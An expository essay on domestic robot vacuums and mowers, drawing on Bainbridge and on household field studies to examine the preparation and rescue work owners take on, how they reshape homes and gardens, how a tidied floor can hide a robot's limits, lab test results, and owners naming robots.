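Bainbridge's account of leftover tasks fits a robot vacuum closely. The robot cleans the floor, and the owner does the preparation, the rescues and the upkeep, which have nothing in common except that the robot can't do them. Upkeep can include replacing parts, and iFixit's *How to Keep Your Robot Vacuum Running for Years (Not Months)* tells buyers to check that they can easily replace the battery and buy filters, rollers and wheels.

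Limits on attention also mean that even a conscientious owner would miss things. In the survey by Shiokawa and colleagues, the average clean took an hour and 47 minutes, more than three times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively.

Like the Swiss owners who stopped their robots early, the operators of one automated plant Bainbridge knew of took back a task that the machine was supposed to do. Managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connected this with how much people value their own skill. The Swiss owners' motives were probably simpler, since they wanted a clean floor quickly.

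Bainbridge's argument about taking over fits household machines much less well. A chemical process can run out of control while the operator is still working out what has happened, but a robot vacuum stuck under a sofa can stay there until evening. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and a stuck vacuum that stops and sends a message does roughly that. Its owner can look up the fault later or sweep the floor by hand, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they had no time pressure.

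Watching a robot closely is rarely worthwhile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a robot gets stuck in one run out of ten, and each failure takes up ten minutes of the household's time. The average loss is one minute per run, far less than the hour and 47 minutes spent watching to prevent it. Now suppose that one run in a hundred spreads a pet accident across the carpet, which takes five hours to clean up. That adds an average of three minutes per run, which still doesn't justify watching the whole run. It does justify spending 30 seconds checking the floor beforehand, provided that prevents most of the accidents.

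By this reasoning, the parent who would not start the vacuum without being sure the floor was clear was behaving sensibly, and so is an owner with a tidy flat and no pets who waits for alerts. Waiting for alerts makes less sense with a mower, which has blades and works where children may leave things, or in any home where a single mistake would be expensive.

It also assumes that the owner will find out when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. A robot wedged under a sofa has obviously failed, but one with a clogged filter may keep driving, cover the whole floor and return to its dock on time, so its owner sees no reason to step in.

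## How do owners change their homes and gardens to suit the machine?

Owners who know what stops their robot often change their homes so that the robot stops less. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 enthusiasts from an online Roomba forum, and 27 of them had changed their homes for the robot. Roomba owners call this "Roombarization". Some changes, such as picking up socks, last for a single run, while others will probably remain after the robot is gone.

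### From clearing the floor to choosing a flat

Clearing the floor is the shortest-lived change. One Danish household picked things up around the house each morning, and others got into the habit of leaving nothing on the floor. A father in the forum study was pleased that his children now put their toys away before bed without being told, because they knew the Roomba would start early in the morning. When the researchers asked whether this tidying was a burden, people described it as a token of appreciation for the robot's hard work.

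Preparing a room for the robot can also mean moving furniture or securing a carpet. A Roomba review by the American Foundation for the Blind recommends moving small pieces of furniture as well as picking up cables, socks and magazines. In the Swiss study, a man who lived alone spent six months putting his coffee table on the sofa and moving the chairs away before each run. One forum participant taped down all the tassels on a carpet every time he ran the robot.

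He had vacuumed about once a month before the study, and he ran the Roomba daily. If he spent three minutes a day moving the furniture and putting it back, that would come to about nine hours over six months, whereas six monthly half-hour sessions with an ordinary vacuum would have taken three. The robot therefore probably didn't save him any time, but he may well have thought it worthwhile, because it cleaned his floor about 30 times as often and he was happy not to vacuum by hand.

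Shutting the robot out of a difficult room takes less effort, as the Danish owner did by closing the bathroom door before each run. The 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study ran her Roomba only in the kitchen because she was afraid it would mark her Persian carpets. Another woman in the study was glad her robot couldn't cross the door sill, because this kept it in the kitchen. A family whose robot couldn't cross the sill either thought this made it less useful. Somebody still has to clean the closed rooms by hand or carry the robot over the sill.

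Some owners make lasting changes to suit the robot, such as covering cables or removing rugs. A Danish family of six in the Swiss study bought covers for their television and games console cables and spent quite some time fitting them. The mother told Fink and colleagues that the cables had long annoyed her, especially when she was vacuuming, but that the robot had motivated her to do something about them. The woman with the Persian carpets put away stacks of magazines that had been in her living room for more than two years, because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them. One forum participant threw out her living-room rug after its long pile repeatedly caught in the robot's brushes.

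Other owners altered the furniture or the building. One Danish owner bought new legs for a couch to raise it above what they called "the magical 10cm threshold", so that the robot could drive underneath. The same household removed the doorsteps of every room the robot had trouble entering or leaving. After that, they could start it remotely to clean the whole home and no longer had to vacuum by hand. At least four other Danish households removed doorsteps too, and one made special feet for its loudspeakers to keep the robot from scratching them. A forum participant replaced an old refrigerator with one the Roomba could fit under, though the owner may have needed a new refrigerator anyway and chosen it with the robot in mind.

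Some of these alterations may be unnecessary. A Danish couple had hoped their robot would fit under the couch, but it did not. They said that frequent cleaning of the rest of the floor had reduced the dust and dog hair under the couch anyway.

The biggest changes were outdoors. All 13 mower owners in the Danish study had altered their gardens at least slightly. Several sank a trampoline into the ground, and others removed flower beds or put up fences to keep the mower from driving into a lake. One household replaced the grass in front of the house with stones and the grass at the side with tiles, which helped them get rid of their manual mower.

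Some owners also think about the robot when they choose furniture or a home. One Danish owner had not changed any furniture but checked that anything new would work with the vacuum. Another had designed a new house with a robot in mind. A couple who borrowed a robot for ten days decided to buy one and started looking at door thresholds and small corners in the flats they viewed. They then leased a flat they described as "robot friendly". They had wanted to move for a long time, so the robot affected which flat they chose rather than whether they moved.

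### Three summers with a robot mower

In the 2017 working paper *Investigating inseparability, agency and becoming*, Guri Verne, an informatics researcher at the University of Oslo, describes how a robot mower changed her garden in Norway between 2014 and 2016. She wanted to mow less, but she also wanted a garden with plenty of variety.

In its advertisement, the manufacturer showed people relaxing while the machine mowed. It also warned that the mower worked better in a plain, square garden with few obstacles and could not manage stairs or slopes steeper than 20%. Parts of Verne's garden were steeper than that. She thought about the purchase for several months, talked to neighbours who had the same kind of mower, and visited their gardens to watch it work.

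Verne and her husband installed the mower themselves. They put the charging station partly under the veranda, pegged a boundary wire round the lawn, and laid a guide wire to lead the mower back to the station. The mower then kept stopping on the way up a slope with the error message "too steep". The slope was gentler where an old tree stump stood, so they decided to remove the stump, which Verne had planned to decorate with flower pots. The stump grinder left a large pile of soil and wood chips. The couple cleared it with a spade and a wheelbarrow and sowed new grass, and her husband laid the wire around the bare patch so the mower could keep working in the meantime.

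The mower took over the regular mowing of the main lawn, but the couple had to lay and adjust wire, deal with error messages, and protect the charging station from heavy rain because the veranda did not keep the rain off. Schneiders and colleagues, summarising a later version of Verne's study, describe this as less manual gardening and more work like an engineer's or electrician's.

The new work included restarting the mower. Each time it stopped with an error, somebody had to go out, enter a PIN and start it again. This took about two minutes, so 30 restarts would use up an hour of the time saved on mowing. The mower stopped often, particularly when the grass was wet, and if nobody was home to restart it, the couple lost several hours of mowing.

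The couple also had to change how they used the garden. They could not leave a sprinkler on the lawn during the day, because the hose was too thin to stop the mower and the blades might cut it. A forgotten spade could also damage the blades, and the metal foot of the trampoline had already done so. The family began to use the trampoline less, and moved it often when they did use it. When Verne's daughter was trying out tents for a holiday, they kept the mower switched off the whole time.

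Apples were the most persistent problem. The mower would run over a fallen apple and break down with pieces between the blades. In apple season, Verne checked the lawn every morning before work, again when she came home, and if possible before bed. She doesn't say how long this took, but at five minutes a round, three rounds a day would add up to an hour and three-quarters a week, which might be more than the mowing had taken.

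Verne's taste in gardens also began to change. She had been growing a sapling to replace the stump, but it stood where the mower often passed, so she became less inclined to protect it. She stopped finding some stone steps charming because they kept the mower from a small patch of lawn below. The couple still mowed by hand in places the robot couldn't reach. They cut the boundary wire several times while mowing across it, so they stopped mowing the steep ground just outside it. This left the edge of the robot's territory clearly visible. Verne sometimes felt that she was working for the mower and spending more time on it than on her plants.

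This is only one garden, and it suited the machine poorly from the start. A flat lawn without an apple tree would have caused much less trouble, and some newer mowers need no boundary wire. But Verne had prepared more carefully than most buyers probably do. She expected the installation work, but the manufacturer's requirements, which described the shape of a suitable garden, did not prepare her for the daily habits.

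Schneiders and colleagues cited Verne's study for the risk that owners might reject a mower if the new tasks demanded too much of them. None of the 24 households in their own study came close to thinking the exchange was bad. After three summers, Verne's sapling was still growing and she too had kept her mower, despite her complaints.

### Why the Swiss households were less willing

Fink and colleagues concluded that the households they studied generally didn't like changing their homes for the robot. The forum and Danish studies suggest nearly the opposite.

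| Study | Who took part | How they got the robot | Changes to the home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | Enthusiasts | Mostly bought it | 27 of 30 households made at least one |
| Danish | Mostly current owners, some from Facebook groups | Bought it, except for three households with a ten-day loan | All 13 mower owners altered the garden; most participants were willing to adapt |
| Swiss | Volunteers with some interest in having a robot | Received it free | Some changes, mostly in the first two weeks, but general reluctance |

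The Swiss researchers thought household size might matter, since someone who lives alone can simply remove a difficult carpet, while a family has to agree on it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Of the 30 forum participants, eight were single and 22 lived with a partner. Even if all eight single people had changed their homes, at least 19 of the other 22 must have done so too. In the Swiss study, a family of six fitted the cable covers, while a woman living alone left her Persian carpets where they were.

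The Danish results don't support this explanation either. Schneiders and colleagues name four households that were unwilling or unable to change the home for a vacuum, and two of them were people living alone. Both lived in flats, and they had owned their robots for only two weeks and three months. The five households named as removing doorsteps all lived in houses. A tenant usually can't remove a doorstep, whatever the rest of the household thinks. The type of building may matter more than the number of people in it, but this is only a guess, because the study did not record who rented.

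Paying for the robot is another possible reason, since the Swiss households had spent nothing on theirs, but people also make changes for robots that cost them nothing. Of the three Danish households that borrowed a robot, one kept all cables off the floor, and another was the couple who chose a robot-friendly flat. The Atlanta households also got their Roombas free, and the model that Sung's group based on them includes changes to the home as a normal stage of adoption. Buyers may go further, since the documented cases of people removing doorsteps or replacing large appliances come from the studies of owners.

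The findings probably differ because of who took part. Sung and colleagues chose people whose forum posts already showed a strong attachment to the robot, and 13 of the 30 households also owned another kind of robot. Owners who had given up on their Roomba because they didn't want to rearrange their homes were unlikely to be posting on the forum. The Danish researchers also recruited mostly people who were still using a robot. The Swiss researchers kept visiting all their households for as long as they could, including those that had stopped using the robot, so they heard from people who did not think the effort worthwhile.

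Of the three Swiss households that adopted the robot for good, one had fitted the cable covers and another had moved the coffee table. These owners may have made the changes because they already liked the robot, or they may have come to like it because the changes made it work, and a sample of nine households is too small to show which.

The studies also measured different things. The forum study counted any household that had made a change, even if somebody had only lifted a cable off the floor. The Swiss study described a general attitude and did not give a count. At least three of its nine households, and probably more, would have met the forum study's standard.

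The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. The Swiss participants readily got rid of things that already annoyed them, such as cables and old magazines, but resisted giving up things they valued, such as a good carpet. A household's willingness to adapt can also vary with the machine. One Danish family of four was among the households that did not change their homes for the vacuum, but it had sunk its trampoline into the ground for the mower.

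### Designing spaces for robots

Owners usually adapt a home by trial and error, after the robot has got stuck. Some engineers would like architects and designers to do more of this in advance. In *Design principles for robot inclusive spaces*, Elara, Rojas and Chua (2014) argue that researchers have put much work into designing robots but very little into "design for robots", meaning objects and rooms that suit them. They derived four principles from a case study of a Roomba. *Design Principles for Robot Inclusive Spaces* (Mohan, Rojas and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper from the same group, explains what the principles mean.

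| Principle | Meaning | Possible example at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability | The robot's sensors can easily detect obstacles and landmarks | Covering a floor-length mirror that a laser registers as another room |
| Accessibility | The robot can get around without steps, thresholds or slippery floors | Removing a doorstep |
| Activity | People and robots can share the space without getting in each other's way | Running the vacuum while everyone is out |
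| Safety | Neither the people nor the robot come to harm | Fencing off a pond from the mower |

The 2013 paper applied these ideas to a robot meant to carry laboratory samples around a hospital in Singapore. The robot used sonar, which detects objects by the echoes of sound pulses. When a pulse hits a smooth surface at an angle, it can bounce away instead of returning, and the robot misses the wall or chair. The researchers recommended non-reflective finishes for the walls, window panels and doors, rather than better sensors. Their fifth principle, manipulability, applies to robots that handle objects. For example, a hospital can install automatic doors so that the robot doesn't need to turn door handles.

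The philosopher Luciano Floridi has a broader term, "enveloping", for fitting surroundings to a machine's limits. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates in a closed box where racks hold them in position, so it doesn't need to find or grasp anything, but somebody has to load it. Similarly, a boundary wire keeps a mower out of flower beds it cannot recognise. Elara and colleagues propose that designers plan such changes, but enveloping can also happen gradually and without a plan, as it did in Verne's garden.

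### Sensible engineering or shifted labour?

Changing the surroundings is often much easier than improving the machine. *How the team at ROAR conceives the robot of the future*, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where Elara's group works, describes tests of cleaning robots with IKEA chairs, in which small changes to furniture, such as the number of legs, greatly affected how well the robots performed. The test room that Lanctot describes contains several pieces of furniture chosen because they cause trouble, including a coat rack with thin, sloping legs that can act as a ramp and lift the robot off the floor. An owner can solve that problem by moving the rack.

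Designers may also be able to find such problems before anybody moves in. SUTD's *Designing Environments That Are Robot-Inclusive* (2024) reports that researchers simulated buildings to assess whether a robot would suit them, which avoids some of the difficulties of real-life testing.

The changes can benefit people too. A floor without doorsteps is easier for someone in a wheelchair, and *Designing Human-Robot Coexistence Space* (2020) used a computer to arrange living rooms and offices so that both a wheelchair robot and a person with a mobility disability could get around. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024), which describes an enclosure where a robot played with cats, points out that many people like arranging their homes and are good at it. Adapting the room lets them influence how a robot behaves without knowing any robotics.

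However, the person who adapts a home is rarely the one who decided what the robot could do. A hospital that buys a delivery robot also controls its own walls, so it can compare the price of matt paint with the price of better sensors. A manufacturer of robot vacuums chooses the sensors but leaves its customers to deal with their doorsteps. The manufacturer saves money on every robot, and competition may lead it to pass some of that on as a lower price, but its customers spend the time adapting their homes. Mohan and colleagues consider only the cost of the robot's hardware, to keep their discussion simple, which makes that time easy to overlook.

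iRobot claimed to have sold 6 million Roombas by 2010. If owners had spent one hour per robot lifting cables off the floor, they would have spent 6 million hours in total, or about 3,000 years of full-time work. Engineers have to develop better obstacle avoidance only once, though it makes each robot more expensive.

Adapting a space to robots can also make it worse for people. The hospital team listed raised floor markings, which help blind people find their way, among the features that might obstruct their robot. One of the team's guidelines was to keep such adaptations for other groups separate from the robots' paths, which could give either the robots or the people a longer route. The losses at home are usually smaller, such as children using a trampoline less.

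Some families decide that the robot is unsuitable, rather than their home. Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* reports on a study by the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi, in which some people decided that having the robot clean under the furniture was worth the effort of keeping clutter off the floor. But a family with many fringed rugs concluded that the robot "was not designed for this kind of house".

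Whether a change is sensible depends mostly on how often somebody has to repeat it and what they give up. Clipping a cable to the wall takes a few minutes, lasts for years and makes the room tidier, although it may also help hide the robot's limits. Checking the lawn for apples three times a day is work that the mower has created. Removing a doorstep or a flower bed falls in between, because it is quick but hard to undo, and the owner's next robot may not need it.

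Buyers could judge this better if manufacturers told them about the work owners have to do as well as the technical requirements. Verne knew the maximum slope before she bought her mower, but information about fallen fruit would probably have been more useful to her.

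## Does a prepared home hide what the machine cannot do?

A household that clears the floor before every run rarely finds out how its robot handles a cluttered floor, so tidying can hide the robot's limits.

A robot vacuum fails mostly in particular situations, such as when it meets a cable or a fringed rug. Its owner learns to remove these obstacles, after which nearly every run goes well and the owner comes to trust the robot. If the owner then praises the robot in a review or to a friend, that praise reflects both the robot and the cleared floor, but the friend gets only the robot. Any count of completed runs that a manufacturer keeps has the same problem, because it doesn't show whether someone cleared the floor first.

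Owners can also hide a robot's limits by choosing where it runs. Vaussard and colleagues broke down the cleaning diaries of the Swiss households by room. The kitchen accounted for 17% of cleaning with an ordinary vacuum and 35% with the robot, while the bathroom accounted for 35% with the vacuum and only 2% with the robot. People said they were afraid to let the robot drive over wet spots, and they thought it would do badly in such a small room. They may have been right, but they rarely ran it there to find out.

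Correcting a machine's work by hand can have the same effect. The Swiss households that kept using the robot still vacuumed by hand sometimes to get the corners clean. This also removed the dirt that would have shown them how much the robot was missing.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot fails in 40% of its runs on an uncleared floor and 4% on a cleared one. Clearing the floor takes five minutes, and rescuing the robot after each failure takes ten.

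| Over 50 runs | Floor cleared first | Floor left as it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 2 | 20 |
| Preparation | 250 minutes | None |
| Rescues | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Total work | 270 minutes | 200 minutes |

An owner who always clears the floor sees two failures instead of 20. The owner spends 250 minutes on preparation and saves 180 minutes of rescues, which is 70 minutes more work than someone who never prepares. On average, preparation prevents 0.36 failures per run and saves 3.6 minutes of rescue time, so it saves time overall only if it takes less than 3.6 minutes per run.

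The owner may still think clearing the floor is worthwhile. Those 70 minutes result in 18 more completed runs, or about four minutes of clearing per extra run, and the owner can do it at a convenient time instead of coming home to a stuck robot.

After watching the robot succeed in 48 of 50 runs, the owner might reasonably tell a sister that it works 96% of the time. The sister buys the same model but doesn't clear her floor. Her robot fails in two runs out of five, and she may well think it is faulty.

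Owners sometimes forget to prepare, which gives them a chance to learn what the robot cannot do. If the owner skipped the preparation for five of the 50 runs, those five would produce two failures on average and the other 45 would produce 1.8, so about half of the failures would come from a tenth of the runs. But people probably skip the preparation mostly when the floor already looks clear. The robot would then do better in those runs than on a typical uncleared floor, and the owner might conclude that preparation makes little difference.

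A computer simulation gives some idea of how much clutter can matter. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) tested a simulated iRobot Create, a small robot vacuum, in randomly generated rooms. Each room had a dining table with chairs, one of them fallen over, and a couch with a coffee table in front of it. The researchers scattered between 0 and 16 toys on the floor and ran 25 simulations for each number of toys. The robot had to cover at least a third of the room within five minutes.

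On average, it did clearly worse against this target as the number of toys rose. With 16 toys, it missed the target in 11 of 25 runs (44%), which is close to the invented 40% only by coincidence. The simulated robot failed by covering too little floor in a short time, and a real owner might have let it keep going. The toys were also simple shapes such as boxes and cones, which can block a robot but can't wrap around its brush as a cable can.

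### Showing the robot to other people

One owner in the forum study took his new Roomba to his parents' house, which nobody had prepared for a robot, so they could see whether they wanted one. He told Sung and colleagues that he "ended up being very protective of it" because the house was full of things that could jam or trap it.

This is like the second home in the worked example, but it is weak evidence that preparation had misled him. He didn't say that the robot had failed, and his worry shows that he already knew how much it depended on a suitable floor. His parents were more likely to be misled, because if he followed the robot around and moved things out of its way, they would have seen it do better than it would have alone.

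Such demonstrations can sell robots. The study also quotes an owner, possibly the same man, who took his Roomba to his parents' house to show how well it worked. His parents bought two, and their neighbour and his aunt each bought one. How well those four robots worked would have depended partly on what the buyers left on their floors.

All 30 participants had shown their Roombas to visitors at home, and 27 had changed their homes to suit the robot. Most visitors therefore probably saw it in a home where somebody had already dealt with the worst obstacles, and they couldn't easily notice that something, such as a rug, had been removed.

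### Finishing a run and cleaning the floor

A robot can finish a run without cleaning the floor well, and preparation mostly helps it finish. Picking up a cable keeps the brush from jamming but doesn't help the robot get sand out of a carpet. An owner who clears the floor may therefore see the robot return to its dock run after run and assume the floor is clean.

The laboratory tests by Vaussard and colleagues measured several things that an owner would struggle to see. The researchers spent three months testing their seven robots, which cost $250 to $600. Three drove mostly at random, three navigated by tracking the ceiling with a camera, and one used a laser. Each made five to 11 runs in the mock-up apartment, and software calculated from the overhead camera's pictures how much of the floor the robot's body had passed over. A run ended when the robot returned to its dock or its battery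 ran out.

The random-walk robots were slow partly because they could not reliably tell how much floor they had covered, so they usually kept going long after they stopped reaching new areas. Among the faster mapping robots, two camera models often missed the gap between the sofa and the wall, but the third reached it in all 11 of its runs. It drove in narrower strips and took longer than the other mapping robots.

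An owner who judged these robots by how quickly they finished would have preferred the ones that missed the gap. Dirt would have built up behind the sofa, where people seldom look. The researchers had a similar problem. Their camera couldn't see under the sofa, so they left that area out of the results.

In the cleaning tests, the researchers spread 15 grams of flour, sand and wood shavings over a square metre of floor, let the robot clean for up to seven and a half minutes and weighed what it had collected. They repeated this three times for each robot and surface. On smooth concrete, an ordinary Dyson vacuum picked up more than 98%, while most of the robots picked up about 90%. On short-pile carpet, even the best robot left nearly ten of the 15 grams behind. None could clean long-pile carpet, because they sat too close to the ground.

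The researchers also filled a crack 6 millimetres deep with the mixture. The robots that drew more power did much better here, and a straight line fitted to the results gives this relationship:

share collected from the crack = 0.041 × power in watts − 0.47

By this formula, a robot drawing 20 watts would collect about 35% of the dirt, and one drawing 30 watts about 76%. Differences in power accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the results. The link was weaker on carpet, where ten extra watts went with only about seven more percentage points of dirt collected, and practically absent on smooth concrete.

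An owner with smooth floors would have had little chance of noticing a robot's weak suction, because the robot would have picked up about as much as a stronger model until the owner bought a carpet or moved to a house with gaps between the floorboards. A home can hide a robot's limits even if nobody has prepared it.

Owners did notice some cleaning faults. The Swiss participants consistently found that the robot had trouble moving between different kinds of floor, and that when it drove onto a carpet, it dropped dirt it had already collected. They were particularly annoyed when it left dirty spots in the middle of a room. The dirt left by these faults is visible where people walk, unlike fine sand deep in a carpet.

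### The electricity nobody sees

Energy use is even harder for an owner to judge. Vaussard and colleagues connected a recorder to each robot's battery and also measured the power drawn at the wall socket. In the laser robot, the suction and brushes used about 79% of the power during cleaning, and the laser used about 6%. Mapping therefore added little to a robot's power use, and it saved energy overall by shortening the run.

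The researchers estimated that the fastest robot would use about 18 kilojoules to clean the test apartment, while a person with an ordinary vacuum would use at least 300. On these figures, a robot that ran every day would use less than half as much energy in a week as a person who vacuumed once.

This comparison leaves out the dock. With a charged robot sitting on it, the dock drew 3.2 to 8.1 watts, depending on the model. Over a week, that comes to about 1,900 to 4,900 kilojoules, or roughly 6 to 16 times the energy needed to vacuum the apartment by hand. The ratio would be smaller in a larger home, where hand vacuuming would use more energy and the dock would use the same amount. Charging also wasted energy, and the two worst robots lost more than half of the electricity before they could use it.

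If their Roombas were like the robots in the laboratory, the Swiss households that unplugged their docks were probably saving most of the electricity the robots would otherwise have used. They were right to suspect the dock, even though none of the robots would have shown them how much electricity it used. Vaussard and colleagues thought these households overreacted.

### What recent tests add

Vaussard and colleagues tested the robots in something like a prepared home. Nothing in the apartment moved, and the researchers acknowledged that it lacked some of the difficulties of a real household. They also said they had not tested how robust the robots' navigation was. Their results therefore show how well the robots cleaned when little got in their way, but give little indication of how they would have coped with a cluttered room such as a child's bedroom.

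CNET's more recent tests measure cleaning and obstacle avoidance separately. According to Techwalla, the laboratory weighs the sand on panels of hardwood, low-pile carpet and medium-pile carpet before and after cleaning, and averages five runs on each. To test avoidance, the laboratory sets out a lamp cord, a pet toy, a sock and three lots of fake pet waste. Only nine of the 24 robots avoided at least three of these six obstacles and picked up at least 40% of the sand on average.

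The Roomba 205 DustCompactor picked up 99.27% of the sand from hardwood, the best result of any model in the tests, but it avoided only one of the six obstacles. Tidying up first could hide that weakness. An owner with wooden floors who always did so might honestly review the robot as nearly perfect, while a family that left socks and cables on the same kind of floor might honestly call it hopeless.

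Even careful tests of how well robots clean carpet can produce very different results. In Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum of 2026*, the top-ranked robot removed 93% of the sand embedded in the test carpet. The best robot in CNET's tests removed about 48% from medium-pile carpet. The laboratories tested different models with different methods, and probably on different carpets, so owners can't tell from either figure what to expect at home. They can't easily check the figures themselves either, because they don't know how much sand was in their carpet to begin with.

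Average owner ratings can hide the same differences. Consumer Reports found that one Eufy robot was excellent on bare laminate but only middling on carpet, while the brand as a whole got a decent rating for owner satisfaction. People with laminate presumably have more reason to be satisfied than people with carpet, but the brand's single rating combines both groups.

### Has anyone measured masking?

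No one seems to have tested robots in the same homes before and after the owners adapted the homes. The Atlanta, Swiss, Danish and forum studies also did not compare owners' estimates of their robots' reliability with a record of failures. The Roomba case study by Elara and colleagues comes fairly close because it covers how a room can help or hinder a robot vacuum. But it was designed to find principles for designing rooms, and it doesn't show what owners believe about their robots.

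The claim that a prepared home hides a robot's limits is therefore an inference from field reports. It is well established that owners prepare and adapt their homes, and laboratory tests show that many robots have trouble with the objects owners pick up. Whether owners trust their robots too much as a result is much less certain. The Danish researchers worried more that people trust their robots too little.

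Researchers could easily test this directly. They could ask owners to estimate how often their robot would fail on an uncleared floor, then decide at random before each of 50 runs whether the owner should clear the floor, and record each failure. With the rates in the worked example, they would expect about ten failures in 25 uncleared runs and one in 25 cleared runs, a difference too large to put down to luck. They could then compare the owners' estimates with the measured failure rate on uncleared floors, which should be about 40%.

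### Owners know that they tidy up

People who pick up socks for the robot every morning almost certainly know that it has limits, and the forum study supports this. Its participants hoped their Roombas would be reliable but did not expect them to work flawlessly. They told Sung and colleagues that they cleaned the brushes and motors to prevent the "Circle Dance", in which a robot with dusty sensors circles on the same spot. Most of them did this nearly every time they ran the robot, and it took about 15 minutes, so they are unlikely to have thought that the robot managed by itself.

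This is a good reason to doubt that preparation completely deceives the person who does it. But an owner can know that preparation helps without knowing how much. In the worked example, the owner knows about the five minutes of preparation before each run but cannot tell whether the failure rate on an uncleared floor is 10% or 40%.

Some of the forum participants had rearranged their homes before the Roomba arrived, which surprised the researchers. These owners never had a chance to find out how the robot would have handled the original room. Others made changes after watching the robot get caught, so they had seen it fail there. Lasting changes are also easier to forget than daily ones. Someone who picks up socks every day is reminded of the robot's limits each time, but someone who replaced a rug three years ago may not connect the new one with the robot.

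A guest who sees the robot clean the living room, or a relative who inherits the robot, may also know nothing about the work that helps it succeed.

### A prevented failure is a real gain

A household that clears its floor gets more successful runs, and it may not care how the robot would perform elsewhere. Elara and colleagues give this view a theoretical basis in their paper on the hospital robot. They define a service robot's intelligence as its capacity to do its job autonomously, and treat this as depending on both the robot and its surroundings. By this definition, a robot becomes more intelligent in a building if a new wall finish lets it find its way there with cheap sensors.

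This is a sensible way to judge a robot that will stay in one place, just as we judge a train by how it runs on rails. On this view, the owner in the worked example is right that the robot works 96% of the time, as long as the claim covers only that flat, with somebody clearing the floor.

The definition doesn't fit home preparation perfectly, though, because it concerns what a robot can do autonomously. A wall finish keeps working without further help, but a person who clears the floor before each run is still doing part of the job. By this standard, clipping a cable to the wall makes the robot more capable in that room, but picking the cable up every morning does not.

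The failures that preparing the home had prevented will return if the owner moves house, has a baby or can no longer bend down. The prepared home may also not suit a new robot. *Rearrange Indoor Scenes for Human-Robot Co-Activity* (2023) used a computer to rearrange rooms for particular robots and found that a layout designed for one robot only partly suited another. If a robot was too large, no layout might suit it.

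Preparing a home improves the machine's performance, but only in that home. The improvement is misleading when people attribute it to the machine alone, as buyers do when they read other people's reviews. Testing robots in unfamiliar homes would avoid much of this problem.

### Newer robots avoid more objects

Better obstacle avoidance should leave fewer failures for owners to mask by clearing the floor. Vacuum Wars gave a Roborock model 24 out of 24 for obstacle avoidance in mid-2025, and Lanctot reports that the technology has spread from the most expensive robots to mid-range and some budget ones. If a new robot failed in only 8% of runs on an uncleared floor, it would fail four times in 50 runs. Clearing the floor would reduce this to two failures at best, assuming the same 4% rate as before. The owner would spend 250 minutes on preparation to save 20 minutes of rescues.

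But buyers can't assume that their robot will be this good. Seven of the 24 robots in the CNET tests avoided none of the obstacles. Homes & Gardens quoted a tester of five robot vacuums who warned that charging cables could still end up in the brushes of models with object avoidance. Lanctot says navigation "still isn't a solved problem".

A robot that avoids an object also leaves part of the floor dirty. Techwalla explains that in one of CNET's tests, the fake pet waste lies in a corner, and a robot has to leave that area dirty to stay clear of it. A robot that steers round a pile of clothes avoids a failure the owner would have noticed, but owners who want the floor under the clothes clean still have to pick them up.

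Robots may eventually do this tidying themselves. In *Enabling Tidying Tasks in Robotic Vacuum Cleaners*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a Samsung vacuum with folding plates that open at the front and push objects across the floor. They compared it with the Roborock Saros Z70, which has an arm on top, by giving each robot 20 attempts to move each of seven household objects half a metre into a marked area.

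The Saros Z70 succeeded every time with a crumpled tissue, half the time with a slipper, and four times out of 20 with a toy car. It never succeeded with a towel, a textbook, a food container or toy blocks. The plates moved every object in all 140 attempts.

The researchers worked for Samsung, and the task suited a robot that pushes objects better than one that has to grasp them. They chose the objects, used an open, hard floor, and did not test carpets, corners or pushing things along a wall. Someone would also still have to put away a sock that the robot had moved half a metre. But a robot that could reliably push clutter aside and clean underneath would reduce the owner's preparation without requiring them to adapt the room.

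As robots improve, preparation can also hide what they are able to do. An owner whose old robot jammed on every cable may keep picking up cables for the new one, see it succeed, and assume that the tidying is still necessary. This mistake wastes time rather than leading to an unexpected failure, but both happen because the owner has not seen how the robot handles an uncleared floor.

Owners can get that evidence by leaving the floor in its ordinary state for ten runs, provided they are at home and nothing on it would be dangerous or disgusting to run over. In the worked example, the older robot would fail about four times and the newer one about once. Ten runs are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they would usually show whether the daily tidying was still worth doing.

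## Does naming a robot make its owner more forgiving?

There is little evidence that naming a robot vacuum makes owners more patient with its failures, although owners who name theirs often seem patient. People who are already fond of a robot may be more likely both to name it and to put up with it. The idea that attachment helps owners live with an unreliable robot comes mainly from the forum study, whose researchers sought out attached owners.

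### Finding the enthusiasts

Sung and colleagues collected 760 messages from 137 discussion threads on a public Roomba forum. They found at least one expression of attachment in 188, or about a quarter. They then used the posts to find and interview owners who had described strong ties to their robot without being asked. Eighteen gave phone interviews and 12 answered by email. The 30 participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Austria, and had owned a Roomba for ten months on average. Twelve had more than one, including a person with nine who was waiting for two more.

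Twenty-one of the 30 owners had named their robot, 16 used gendered terms for it, always male, and 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or a character of its own. When the researchers asked who lived in the household, three people listed their Roomba, with its name and age. One family drew the name out of a hat. Another renamed its robot from Robocop to Aarnold, which seemed to suit it better.

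At least three owners named their robot without seeing it as a character, since 21 had named theirs and only 18 saw a character in it. Some names were practical, helping a family tell several robots apart or talk about the one they had. One of the fondest owners, who called her robot her baby, had not named it because she thought "Roomba" expressed its nature well enough.

### From fondness to patience

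Sung and colleagues suggest that attachment helps people cope with unreliability. A robot that jams under a chair makes work for its owner, but the forum participants often didn't complain about the work. They worried about the robot and felt sorry for it when it got stuck. Watching to see whether it would avoid an obstacle became entertainment. Some said that tidying up for it was the least they could do.

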